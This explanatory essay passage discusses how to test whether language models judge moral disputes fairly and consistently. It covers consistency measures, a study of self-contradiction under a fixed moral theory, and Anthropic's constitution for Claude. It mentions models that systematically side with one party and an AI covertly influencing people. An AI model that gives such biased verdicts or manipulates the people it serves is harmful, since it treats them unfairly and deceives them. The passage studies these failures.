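A model can give stable verdicts that are wrong. If it always sides with managers, its verdict won't change when the colleague tells the story. If it finds every narrator at fault, it will never clear both sides, so it will score 0% on Klem and Peters's measure even though it is unfair to half the people who consult it. Similarly, an egoist who offers nothing and accepts anything passes the role-reversal consistency test without being fair.

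If a model both clears and blames the manager for the same act, at least one verdict must be wrong. Stability is therefore necessary for reliable judgment, but not sufficient. Checking whether a verdict is correct requires some other standard, and the majority opinion of Reddit users is a doubtful one. Klem and Peters themselves warn against treating the forum's verdicts as objective moral truth.

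A model told which moral theory to use may still contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models related questions about the same situation while keeping to a single theory, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Between almost none and 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the theory and the situation. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may have been reasonable, and larger models might do better. Still, telling a model to "apply the golden rule" may not make it apply the rule consistently.

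*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to give its model, Claude, in training. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as humbly as open empirical ones, to take moral intuitions seriously as evidence, and not to adopt a fixed ethical framework.

One of the document's rules of thumb does consider the recipient's side. If Claude expects that someone would be upset to learn how it is trying to influence them, Anthropic wants it to treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. This is closer to the platinum rule than to the golden-rule test because it depends on the recipient's reaction. But a warning sign doesn't give the recipient a veto, so this rule of thumb avoids the platinum rule's problem with the criminal who wants to go home.
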